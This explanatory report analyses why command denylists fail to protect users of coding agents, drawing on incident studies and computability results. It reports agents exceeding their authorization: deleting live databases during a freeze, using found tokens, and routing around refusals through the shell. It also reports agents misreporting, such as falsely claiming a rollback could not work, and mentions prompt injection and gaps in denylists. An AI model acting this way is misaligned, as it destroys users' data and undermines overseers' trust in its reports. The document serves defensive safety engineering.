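# Why command denylists fail for coding agents and what context-sensitive authorization would require

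## What is a command denylist, and what is it meant to stop?

A command denylist is a list of text patterns that a program checks before it runs a shell command. If the command matches a pattern, the program refuses to run it. Denylists are a common safeguard in coding agents, which are language models that work on software by reading files, editing them and running commands in a loop. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor are examples. Denylists are meant to stop these agents from running dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder, overwrite a project's history or alter a live database.

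### From a request to a running process

Suppose a developer starts an agent in a project folder and types that the tests are failing because of stale build files. The harness, which is the software around the model that carries out its actions and applies the permission rules, sends this message to the model with descriptions of the available tools. The model has no access to the disk. It produces text, including tool calls, each of which names a tool and supplies its arguments.

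*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, distinguishes two kinds of tool. Built-in tools use the harness's own code to do fixed jobs, such as reading or editing a file. The shell tool accepts any command line. For example, the model might pass it `rm -rf build && npm test`, which deletes the `build` folder and its contents, then runs the tests.

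The harness checks the call against its rules. If the call passes, the harness hands the text to the shell, which expands any wildcards and variables, finds the programs and starts a process for each. Whenever a process tries to open or delete a file, the operating system checks whether the user's account may do so. The harness then adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle as the core logic of the product, and a single session can repeat it hundreds of times.

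The operating system's check does little to protect users from their own agent, because the agent's process runs as the user. Any command the agent runs, and any script its tests start, has the permission to do whatever the developer can do, such as delete family photographs, push to the company's repository or reach the production server. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning power that a program holds because of the user it runs as, whatever its task. It extends to passwords and access tokens, which developers often keep in configuration files and environment variables. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit an authentication error during a task and began searching those places for other tokens to try. Ordinary file permissions did not stop it, because the account it ran under could read them.

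### The gate of three lists

That leaves the harness to stop bad commands, and most harnesses do this with three lists. The harness blocks commands on the denylist, runs those on the allowlist without asking the user, and asks the user before running those on the ask list.

In Claude Code, a deny rule can be written as `Bash(rm *)`, where "Bash" is the name of the shell tool and the star stands for any text. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness first splits a compound command at its separators, so the example above becomes `rm -rf build` and `npm test`. It strips a few wrappers, such as the one that sets a time limit, and compares each piece with the rules. If any piece matches, the harness blocks the whole call. The rule therefore blocks `rm -rf build`, `rm notes.txt` and an `rm` aimed at the user's home folder alike. It doesn't block `rmdir`, because the space before the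 star is part of the pattern. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form of a command that the model usually produces and is not a security boundary around the program.

The developer with the stale build files made a reasonable request, and the command was a normal way to carry it out, but the harness refused the command because of the rule.

When several rules match, products differ in how they decide which one applies. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and stops at the first match. Codex gets the same result by applying the strictest matching decision, as described in OpenAI's *Rules*. The open-source agent OpenCode applies the last matching rule, according to OpenCode's *Permissions*. Google's Gemini CLI gives each rule a priority number and applies the matching rule with the highest number, according to Google's *Policy engine*.

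Suppose a team wants to block every command to Amazon's cloud except the one that lists storage. A broad deny rule with a narrow allow rule does not work in Claude Code, because deny rules always override allow rules. It works in OpenCode, but only if the allow rule comes after the deny rule. A narrow ask rule can override a broad allow rule in Claude Code but not in Docker's agent tool, which checks deny rules first, then allow, then ask. A team that copied its rules from one product to another could therefore loosen them without noticing.

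What happens to a command that matches no rule matters more than any of this. Gemini CLI asks before running a shell command unless a rule specifies otherwise, and Claude Code in manual mode asks before running anything outside a built-in set of read-only commands. Under those defaults, a command missing from the denylist leads to one more prompt. OpenCode also asks when no rule matches, but each of its agents starts with a base policy whose first line allows every action on every resource. An unlisted shell command therefore runs, and the text rules offer protection only where somebody thought to add them. Users of other tools can create much the same situation by turning off the prompts, as many do once they tire of them. The command-line version of Copilot enforces deny rules even when the user has allowed everything else, so the denylist is then the main text check that remains.

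### Tool policies and sandboxes

All the shell rules described so far are string filters, which look only at the text of a command. Harnesses combine them with two guardrails that work differently.

A policy on a built-in tool applies to an operation that the harness itself performs. Since the harness opens the file, it has the exact path and can refuse by path, without having to predict what a command line will do. This protection covers only the built-in tools. When the model uses the shell instead, programs that the harness's makers did not write read and write the files.

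A sandbox moves the check into the operating system, which confines a process to certain folders and network destinations. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that these limits apply to every command Codex starts, including git, package managers and test runners. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a local Codex command can write only inside the current workspace and temporary folders, and has no network access. Under those limits, `rm -rf build` succeeds in the workspace, while an `rm` mistakenly run on the home folder fails, however the command is written. Codex also makes the folder that holds git's history read-only, so a mistaken deletion can destroy uncommitted edits but not commits.

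Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox must limit both network and file access. A compromised agent could send the user's keys to a stranger if network access were unrestricted, and it could use unrestricted file access to break out of the sandbox and reach the network.

Sandboxes have two weaknesses that matter for accidents. They treat a deletion the user wanted the same as one the user would have forbidden, as long as both happen inside the boundary. Ordinary work also often needs things outside the boundary. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes blocked test suites, project builds and access to graphics processors. After such a failure, the harness typically offers to rerun the command without the sandbox. They counted 41 reports of sandboxes that were too restrictive for the work, too permissive or both.

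Their comparison of six harnesses shows that vendors combine the three guardrails unevenly. The rule counts include allow and ask rules as well as deny rules.

| Harness | File tools inside the project | File tools outside the project | Default shell rules | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask | About 150 | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask before reading, refuse writing | 120 | On, with fallback |
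| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Refuse | 75 | Optional |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None | On, with fallback |
| Copilot in VS Code | Ask before writing | Refuse | 122 | Optional |

These products change quickly, and current documentation already differs from the table. OpenCode's default policy now lets its file tools read and edit files outside the project without a prompt, whereas Zhong and colleagues recorded a default of asking the user. Cursor has moved furthest from lists, and its *Run Modes* documentation describes no denylist of command patterns for users to fill in. In the mode Cursor has recommended since May 2026, allowlisted calls run immediately, other shell commands run in the sandbox when possible, and a second model reviews the rest. Users can write instructions in plain English about what to block, but these only make that model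 more likely to block. A separate setting stops the agent from deleting files automatically.

Copilot in Microsoft's editor VS Code has a milder form of denylist. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, a command marked "false" needs the user's approval but is not blocked. Microsoft calls the automatic approval of terminal commands a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", and recommends the sandbox where the stakes are high. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* notes that this sandbox allows outbound network traffic by default, which makes it looser than Codex's. Of the six, only Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI have a shell denylist that refuses commands outright. Codex's rules govern commands that would run outside the sandbox, so its denylist is a second line of defence behind the sandbox.

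### Three principles from 1975

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out several standards for judging such arrangements in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and three of them apply directly to denylists.

Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses everything except what someone has decided to permit. If the person writing the rules forgets a legitimate request, the system refuses it, and the user complains and gets the rule fixed. A denylist permits by default, so a harmful command that its author forgot to list gets through, perhaps for years, and nobody notices until something breaks. Asking the user to approve every unlisted command largely fixes this, as long as people read the questions.

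Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. A string filter checks the command line once, before the command runs. If the command runs a test suite, the tests may open ten thousand files, and the filter checks none of those accesses. A sandbox comes much closer to complete mediation because the operating system applies its limits as each access occurs.

Least privilege means that a program should hold only the rights its task needs. An agent clearing out a build folder needs only the right to delete that folder. If the agent is unsandboxed, the process that deletes the folder has all of the developer's rights. A denylist removes none of those rights and only blocks certain command strings before they reach the shell.

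### Four ways an agent comes to do harm

What a denylist should stop depends on why the agent would issue a dangerous command. Anthropic gives four reasons in its account of auto mode.

An overeager agent understands the goal and tries to help, but may take a step that the user never authorized, such as using a credential it came across or deleting something that seemed to be in the way. An agent may also make an honest mistake about how far an action reaches, such as assuming that a shared resource is a test copy or that a colleague's branch is its own. Someone may plant instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic reported that it had seen no such case in practice when it drew up the list.

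Overeager actions and honest mistakes are the main concern, and they appear to account for most of the recorded damage. Zhong and colleagues attribute 130 of their 290 reports at least partly to a model taking an action that did not match what the user wanted, and 21 to injected instructions. The true gap is probably narrower, because people whose credentials leak silently seldom know to report it. But the difference is large, and it changes what a filter must do well. An attacker tries to get past the list, whereas a helpful agent mostly issues the commands a competent developer would, in their usual wording. Anthropic observes that an agent's overreach is hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving, carried past the point where the user's permission ended.

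## What have coding agents destroyed, and what did the filters miss?

Coding agents have deleted live databases, source code, project histories and personal documents, usually in the middle of an ordinary task. Four incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 are documented in enough detail to compare what the agent ran with the harm it did. In each, a similar command would have been acceptable against another target or on another day, and nothing in the command's text showed the difference. A fifth incident, the loss of a Swedish television season in October 2026, was reported in the news as an AI accident, but the broadcaster denies that an agent caused it.

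The people affected wrote mostly about access rights and backups, so we have to infer from each action what a denylist would have done.

### Replit: a live database, during a freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a platform whose agent builds and runs apps from plain-English instructions. According to Fortune, the agent ran commands despite a "code and action freeze" that prohibited changes to the live system, and deleted the live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

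The agent then told Lemkin that the rollback function could not restore the data. Lemkin recovered the data by hand and later told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's statements if he had known what he had since learned.

This is one of the two best-attested cases, because the user and the vendor agree on the main facts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from production (the live system that customers use) and called this "unacceptable". The company began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act, none of which involved forbidding more commands.

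The agent's own explanation deserves less weight than Masad's. The agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned no results and had broken an explicit instruction to wait for approval. But a model generates such an explanation after the event, the same way it generates any other text, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

The command did not indicate that a freeze was in effect. An agent that builds an app constantly changes its database, adding tables and clearing out test data. The freeze withdrew permission for all of these changes, but a database command is worded the same before and during a freeze. Masad's statement points to a second missing fact, that the agent could reach the live database.

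### PocketOS: one call to the hosting company

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, described the deletion of its production data in a public post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

A Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It found a token, a string that works like a password, on the user's machine. It used the token to tell Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, to delete a volume (a virtual disk). The volume held the production database, which was gone nine seconds later.

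Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage. Crane spent a whole day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and confirms the deletion, the token and the full recovery. Crane wrote that the call had also destroyed the backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume as the data, but Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable in the dashboard. The recovery favours Railway's version, though Abdelwahab does not specify which copy the company restored from.

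The command was a web request that named an operation, `volumeDelete`, and identified the volume by a long code that didn't show whether it belonged to staging or production. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Railway's system accepted the request, as it would have from a deployment script, because the token was valid and carried far more access than the job needed.

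The text of a command also didn't show whether its effects could be undone. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. A Railway employee explained this to a customer in *Postgress volume lost*, a support forum thread about a volume deleted on 13 April. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to API deletions.

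The PocketOS agent quoted a rule that told it never to run destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is the program that records a project's history, so the rule did not cover a request to delete a disk at a hosting company.

### A live database in the place of a scratch one

In July 2026, the developer of a personal website was using Claude Opus 5 to rework its comparison pages. The developer had connected the agent directly to the site's live database, hosted on Supabase, and had allowed it to run commands and fix problems in the database's structure. This account comes from the developer's Reddit post, as retold by Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") on the Russian security news site SecurityLab.

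The agent was using Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure consistent with a program's code. Prisma does this through migrations, small files that each record one change to the structure. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which reports how two versions of a structure differ. To compare them, Prisma can replay the migrations in a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it wipes first. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow.

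Prisma then wiped all 22 tables in the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated folder of migrations. The reset deleted nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison set-ups, and the site's users, reviews and likes. The tables for blog posts and access keys disappeared entirely because the old migrations didn't include them. The agent gave routine progress reports for several minutes before writing that it had to stop and check for damage, and then that the database was destroyed.

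The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other surviving copies, but had to rebuild the site and refill it. The evidence is thin because it is one person's post about a hobby project, but the mechanism is at least credible because Prisma is designed to wipe a shadow database.

The command was harmful because the address led to the live database. The same command is routine when the address leads to a real scratch database. A filter could read the address, but it would also need to know which system the address led to. The word "diff" would also reassure most people, since it normally means a comparison that changes nothing. A denylist aimed at `DROP` or `TRUNCATE`, the database instructions that remove or empty tables, would have found nothing to match in the agent's command, because Prisma carries out the wipe itself after the harness has finished checking.

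### 48,218 files through directory links

In September 2026, a developer working on Windows asked Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical stock-options data. Most of the jobs went well, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. One job was to rebuild a test environment by refreshing a mirror, or second copy, of the project.

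The fullest account is by Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("'I broke something.' Claude confessed after deleting 48 thousand files"). An existing script could not update a mirror copy in place, so the agent wrote a replacement that would first delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. The agent's script left the junctions in place but followed them and deleted the files in the folders they led to, which belonged to the live project.

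The script deleted 55,550 files, according to its log. Only 7,332 of them came from the old mirror, and the other 87% were the developer's current work. The script finished in 103 seconds, before the agent told the developer to stop and read.

The deletion also reached the `.git` folder, where git keeps a project's history. The developer had no up-to-date remote copy, and SC Media UK describes the history as unrecoverable, so the loss seems to have been permanent or nearly so.

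Nobody has independently confirmed the scale. The figures come from the developer's own analysis in a Reddit post, which had already disappeared when TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered it on 25 September. The mechanism has a precedent, however. One of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, all from before April 2026, describes Claude Code deleting the user's Windows profile folders after following the same kind of link while removing old working copies of a project.

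The user had asked for a fresh mirror, and deleting the old one was a reasonable way to start. But 614 of its folders actually led elsewhere, which could only be discovered by checking the disk. Even a command that named the mirror exactly would therefore have looked correct to a filter and to the developer. If the agent saved its script as a file and then ran it, the command line would have contained the script's name but none of the deletions, leaving a filter even less to check. Claude Code's sandbox was probably unavailable too, since Antipov notes that it does not run on Windows without WSL2, a Linux system that Microsoft supplies as an add-on.

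Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes a related accident to a collision between variables, which are names that stand for values the computer fills in later. A pattern can match a variable's name but can't check its value.

### The television season: a disputed case

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the edited second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. According to the summary in Gil (2026), *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, the production company, Mastiff, had allegedly given an agent access to its server, and the agent had wiped the finished edits beyond recovery. Aftonbladet did not name its sources. The story spread through articles such as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's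 entire edit weeks before release*.

The broadcaster, TV4, instead blames human error and a failed backup, according to Prada's *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (2026). Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) reported on 19 October that TV4 had denied the story of a rogue agent. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) had treated the AI claim as disputed from the first day.

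The loss is not in doubt, since the season needs a complete re-edit and TV4 has moved its premiere from 22 November to 2027. But only anonymous sources say an agent was involved, and TV4 contradicts them. TV4 may prefer to blame a person, or it may be right. No command or log has been published, so the case is not evidence of what filters miss, and it should not count as an agent accident unless firmer evidence appears.

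Even so, in both versions the deletion mattered because no working copy of the edits existed anywhere else. With a good backup, recovery would have taken an afternoon or so, whoever deleted them.

### What a rule would have had to match

For each of the other four cases, one can write a pattern in hindsight that would have stopped the agent, but that pattern would also have blocked legitimate commands. The rules below are hypothetical.

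| Case | A rule that would have matched | Ordinary work the rule would also stop |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Any command that changes the database | Most work on the app when there is no freeze |
| PocketOS | Any request containing `volumeDelete` | Removing test volumes that nobody needs |
| Scratch database | `prisma migrate diff` with any shadow database | The comparison the option exists for |
| Directory links | Running any script the agent has just written | Much of what people use coding agents for |

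The PocketOS rule seems to restrict the agent very little, and a team that used Railway might well have accepted it. But the team would have had to anticipate that operation on Railway, along with every other operation at every other service the agent could reach. The rule for the September case would have made the agent nearly useless.

### The study of 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues assembled a much larger collection for their paper on YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The collection contains 290 reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issue pages (where users post bugs), 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The researchers excluded duplicate reports of the same event and cases in which the user had explicitly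 asked for the destructive action.

The reports cover 13 harnesses. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Gemini for 32 and Copilot for 28, and eight other products share the remaining 35. None of the five cases above is among these reports. Four happened after the collection ended, and the fifth, the Replit case, involved a database, while the study concerns files.

The researchers sorted the reports by how much each one demonstrates:

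- 158 are incidents, in which somebody confirmed harm.
- 49 are exploits, in which somebody demonstrated a way to attack.
- 83 are weaknesses, meaning flaws without any demonstrated harm.

The researchers defined the finer categories by working through 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labelled all 290 reports, and the researchers checked its labels and refined the definitions.

The figures on consequences cover only the 207 incidents and exploits, and exclude unknown values. Overwriting was the most common kind of misuse, at 44%. Typically, an agent replaced a source file with a stub or emptied it. Deletion made up 39%, and leaks of secrets such as passwords and access keys made up 17%. The harm extended beyond the project folder in 42% of the reports.

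The overwriting figure matters because the best-known denylist entries concern deletion. An agent can also ruin a file by writing to it, with either the harness's own editing tool or an everyday command.

Among the reports that show whether recovery was possible, 40% describe harm that nobody could fully undo: 23% involve a total loss, such as personal files without a backup, and 17% a partial loss, such as work the user had not yet committed to git. In another 29%, the damage took substantial effort to repair, and in the remaining 31% it was easy to fix, often with a single git command.

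### Where the harness failed

Zhong and colleagues then looked for causes in all 290 reports, and a report could have several. They found harness failures in 218 reports, model failures in 168, and failures of the user's review in 105. In 147 of the harness failures, an existing guardrail failed. In 52 of these, the guardrail was a filter that inspected the command's text and missed its effect.

Such filters fail in two directions. Many different commands can produce the same effect, so blocking some of them leaves the effect within reach. And one command can have very different effects, depending on its arguments and on the machine it runs on. Several of the 290 reports illustrate the second problem without any attempt to get round a rule:

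- A user interrupted Claude Code, and its shell lost track of which folder it was in. A command to delete everything in the current folder, meant for a build folder, then ran at the top of the project.
- Anthropic's Cowork agent copied a set of files and deleted the originals, which is an ordinary way to move things. The files on the disk were empty placeholders for documents in Apple's iCloud storage, so the copies were empty too, and the user lost 110 sensitive legal documents.
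- Copilot ran the set-up command for a new web project in the wrong folder and deleted everything in the user's development directory. A set-up command is an unlikely entry on anyone's denylist.

The counts of 218 and 52 both include weaknesses as well as accidents. One of the examples Zhong and colleagues give for filters is an allow rule that failed to match a harmless combination of commands, so the user had to answer the same question repeatedly. That is a defect of matching text, but it destroyed nothing. Harnesses also have a large share partly because seven in ten reports came from GitHub issues, many of them on pages that harness makers run so that users can report faults in the harness.

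### Why the reports cannot give a rate

None of these figures shows how often coding agents do damage, because public reports don't supply a total to divide by, such as the number of sessions or commands. The count of accidents is also incomplete, because a report enters the collection only if the user notices the accident and decides to post about it, and the researchers find the post. The collection doesn't show what fraction of accidents it includes. The 158 incidents would represent about 1,600 accidents if it included one in ten, or about 1.6 million if it included one in ten thousand.

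Comparisons between products fail for the same reason. Claude Code has three times as many reports as Gemini, but it may have more users, more active ones, or a more popular page for complaints. Removing duplicates distorts the counts further, because a bug that hits thousands of people can end up as a single entry. One Codex report, about the loss of more than 370 gigabytes of files, mentions at least eight other users with the same problem.

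Some kinds of harm are also easier to see than others. In 83% of the reports that mention when the user noticed the damage, the user noticed it immediately. This probably reflects who writes reports more than how visible the damage usually is. Cases where a filter worked are even harder to see. The collection contains a near miss in which a user asked Copilot to move a file, Copilot proposed deleting an entire folder, and the approval prompt prevented it. Few people would bother to post about that. The 52 failures therefore cannot show how many harmful commands filters have stopped, or what share they let through.

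Press coverage is even more selective. In all four of the well-documented cases, the agent wrote a confession, which the headlines emphasized. Zhong and colleagues found that, among reports that record the agent's reaction, the agent acknowledged the harm in only 21%. In 68% it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account of events. Four reports drawn at random from this group would all contain an acknowledgement only about once in 500 draws. Some of the gap may exist because users pressed the agent for an explanation, but much of it is probably because a confession makes a better story.

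Incident reports are much better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. One well-documented case proves that a kind of failure is possible, and similar cases from different users suggest that it was not a one-off. To learn how often it happens, researchers would need logs from a vendor or a large employer, which also record the sessions in which nothing was lost.

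## Why can the text of a command not settle whether it is safe?

In the four well-documented accidents, the text of the command didn't show that it would do harm. No string filter can solve this problem, however carefully it is written. A little notation helps explain why, and what would fix it.

### One text, two situations

Let c be the text of a command. Let s be the state of the system when the command runs, such as which files exist, where links point and which database an address reaches. Let g be the grant, the permission the user has given, including its scope and duration.

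A string filter is a function f(c) that takes the text of a command c and returns either "run" or "refuse". Harm depends on the command, the state s in which it runs, and the authorization g, so it is a function h(c, s, g). This function equals 1 if running c in state s does damage not covered by g, and 0 otherwise.

*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) defines a deny rule in much the same way, as a test on a command and its arguments, and an operation as a function that turns one state of the machine into another. The rule's result therefore depends only on c, while the operation's effect also depends on s. The definitions omit g, which matters little for the attackers the paper studies, since nobody authorized them.

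Suppose a command c is harmless in one situation, h(c, s₁, g₁) = 0, and harmful in another, h(c, s₂, g₂) = 1. A string filter must treat c the same way in both. If it lets c run, it allows harm in the second situation, and if it refuses c, it blocks a harmless command in the first. Adding patterns doesn't help, because a pattern can only separate commands whose texts differ. A string filter avoids both errors only if every command is either harmful in all the situations where the agent might run it or harmless in all of them.

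In the Replit case the difference was in g, because of the freeze, and in the case of the 48,218 files it was in s, because of the directory links. Sometimes s and g both matter. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and the agent deleted all the project's code. The grant covered a deletion only if the agent had created the file, and a deletion command doesn't contain that information.

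### A thousand database resets

Suppose a company's agents run `npm run db:reset` 1,000 times in a year. The command empties whichever database the project's settings file points to. In 990 runs that is a disposable test database, and in the other 10 it is a live one that nobody meant to empty. The arithmetic works the same way for any mix of test and live databases.

| Rule | Live databases wiped | Harmless resets refused |
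|---|---|---|
| Always run the command | 10 | 0 |
| Always refuse it | 0 | 990 |
| Refuse half the time, at random | 5 on average | 495 on average |
| Refuse it only if the database is live | 0 | 0 |

Only the last rule uses information beyond the command's text. The random rule reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, at the same ratio of 99 needless refusals for each database saved.

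At that rate, banning the command outright does less harm than allowing it if wiping one live database is more than 99 times as bad as one needless refusal. PocketOS's outage lasted 30 hours, or 1,800 minutes. If a needless refusal takes up one minute of a developer's time, and a minute of outage is as bad as a minute of lost developer time, then allowing the command loses 18,000 minutes a year and refusing it loses 990. So a ban can be the right choice when the only alternative is no rule at all. The case for a ban is weaker if agents work overnight with nobody there to run the reset by hand, or if developers get so tired of refusals that they delete the rule.

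The last rule in the table is a function f(c, d), where d is the database that the command will reach. To apply it, the harness could read the settings file and look up the address in a list of live databases. The result has to be correct and stay correct until the command runs. If the lookup mislabelled 1% of databases of each kind, the company could expect about ten needless refusals a year and one wiped live database every ten years, which is far better than either string rule. If the owner actually wanted to reset a live database on two of the ten occasions, perhaps just before a launch, the harness would need g as well as d.

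*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves a general version of this for gates that apply fixed rules to an agent's tool calls. Such a gate can enforce a policy only if it can determine, from the facts its interface supplies, whether the calls so far are acceptable. Any violation of the policy must also occur at a definite point in the run. The paper shows that randomness does not let a gate enforce policies that fail these conditions. Supplying another fact can make a policy enforceable.

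Some evidence suggests that checking facts beyond the command's text helps in practice. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested short Python checks that ran before each action and examined the tool's arguments and the current contents of a database. The benchmark graded agents on the final state of the database, and a wrong write could make a task impossible to finish. Preventing such damage could therefore also raise the number of tasks that agents completed.

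Anthropic has made similar additions to auto mode, in which a second model reviews commands in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the reviewing model is now given the project's git status before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted edits. The command loses nothing if there are no such edits, but otherwise it could erase an afternoon's work. Auto mode also checks whether a push will send code to a public, private or trusted destination, since a push that is routine for a private repository could leak code if the repository is public.

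A team can sometimes put the missing fact into the text. If every live database had "live" in its name, and every command had to name its database, a string filter could tell the 10 resets from the 990. This works as long as everyone follows the naming convention. It would not have worked for PocketOS, whose hosting company identified each volume by a code that didn't indicate its purpose.

### Many commands, one effect

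Many different commands can also cause the single effect that a filter's author wants to prevent. Chen and Lin examined 1,709 real denylists and seven kinds of file operation. Depending on the operation, 69.0 to 98.6% of the lists that targeted it did not fully block it.

Those percentages measure gaps in the lists, not how often accidents happen, since a helpful agent mostly uses the ordinary wording. But it may also treat a refusal as a technical obstacle and finish the job another way, without intending to evade anything. Zhong and colleagues found that in 77 of their 290 reports, restrictions on the harness's own file tools failed because they did not apply to the shell.

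A longer denylist misses fewer harmful commands but needlessly refuses more safe ones. Any program that runs code can delete a file, including language interpreters, build tools and test runners, and a list that covered all of them would stop the agent from doing most of its work. The company makes the same tradeoff when it replaces the first rule in the table with the second.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

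A more ambitious checker might read the whole script that a command runs and predict what it will do. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a limit on such predictions. If a property depends on what a program does rather than how it is written, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

The proof starts by supposing that a checker could always determine whether a program will delete the customer table. For any program M, we could then write a new program that runs M in isolation, so that M cannot delete the table itself, and then deletes the table. The new program deletes the table exactly when M finishes, so the checker could determine whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

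*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproven, is true. It passes every test of up to a million steps, but those tests cannot show what it would do later. More generally, watching a program can confirm that it has broken a prohibition, but no method of checking evidence can certify every program that never will.

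In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) restate Rice's theorem for the actions that programs perform, since a program can do harm without finishing. They also prove that if a model can output every possible text, any checker for a policy on those actions gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs.

*The Two Boundaries* (2026) concludes from the theorem that no analysis of a program's code, and no monitor of the program as it runs, can determine for every program whether it will violate a policy. This is right about prediction, but a monitor doesn't need to predict if it can wait until the program attempts an action. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly, provided it sees every action just before it happens and can stop it. A sandbox comes close to this for writes outside a project folder. Someone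 still has to specify which actions are harmful, and whether a deletion inside the folder is harmful again depends on s and g.

The theorem also doesn't establish how often a checker will be wrong, because even infinitely many errors could all fall on programs that nobody ever writes. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed distribution of outputs, there is a checker that stops every harmful output and blocks harmless ones as rarely as desired, although no general method produces it. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs and some that refer to their own checker, Pérez-Acle found that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". That is encouraging for preventing accidents, because an agent clearing out a build folder isn't trying to defeat the checker.

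Restrictions also make the problem easier. If a policy covers only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, a checker can decide whether the program complies by running it for that many steps. This may take a lot of computation, because Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must use essentially all of those steps on some programs. A checker can also refuse whatever it cannot prove harmless. Amer and colleagues cite abstract interpretation, a method of program analysis that can overestimate what a program might do, so that it produces false alarms but doesn't miss real violations.

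Denylists fail because a string filter lacks information. Anyone who knows which database `npm run db:reset` will reach can easily predict the result, but the text of the command doesn't include that fact. People sometimes cite Rice's theorem as the reason, but it describes a different problem. The checker in Pérez-Acle's proofs has the rules, all the code and unlimited time, but no method of computing the answer. Even a checker that could solve Turing's halting problem would still lack information such as whether Replit's user had lifted the freeze.

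A denylist is easy to enforce because, as Amer and colleagues point out, a simple program can check for a list of banned phrases without error. A denylist can therefore block every string it lists and still fail to prevent the losses it was meant to stop.

### Allowlists fail more safely, with the same defect

Allowlists follow the principle of fail-safe defaults, so a gap in one results only in a prompt or a refusal. For example, Anthropic's documentation describes a rule intended to permit downloads from GitHub. The rule doesn't match a request with an option before the address, so the developer has to answer an extra prompt.

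An allow rule also depends only on the command's text. Once `npm run db:reset` is on the allowlist, the harness runs it regardless of which database it will reset. If 10 of 1,000 runs each target a different live database, all 10 databases are wiped.

The way people create these rules makes this more likely. When Claude Code asks about a shell command, the user can often choose "Yes, and don't ask again". The harness then saves a rule that usually applies to all future sessions in that repository. The user judged the command in one state and under one grant, but the rule applies that judgement to every later state and grant. If the 1,000 resets come in random order, the first prompt has a 99% chance of concerning a disposable database. A developer who sensibly approves it and chooses not to be asked again will get no prompt for the live ones. Claude Code's approvals for file changes, by contrast,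 expire when the session ends. Copilot lets users approve terminal commands for the current session or for all future ones, and approving a prefix such as `npm run build` covers any arguments that follow it.

The best entries for an allowlist are commands that are harmless in every state, such as `ls`, which lists the files in a folder. Claude Code has a built-in set of these read-only commands, but Anthropic had to add exceptions that depend on more than the command's name. For example, Claude Code requires the user's approval for a command that moves to a different folder and runs git there, because git can run scripts stored in that folder.

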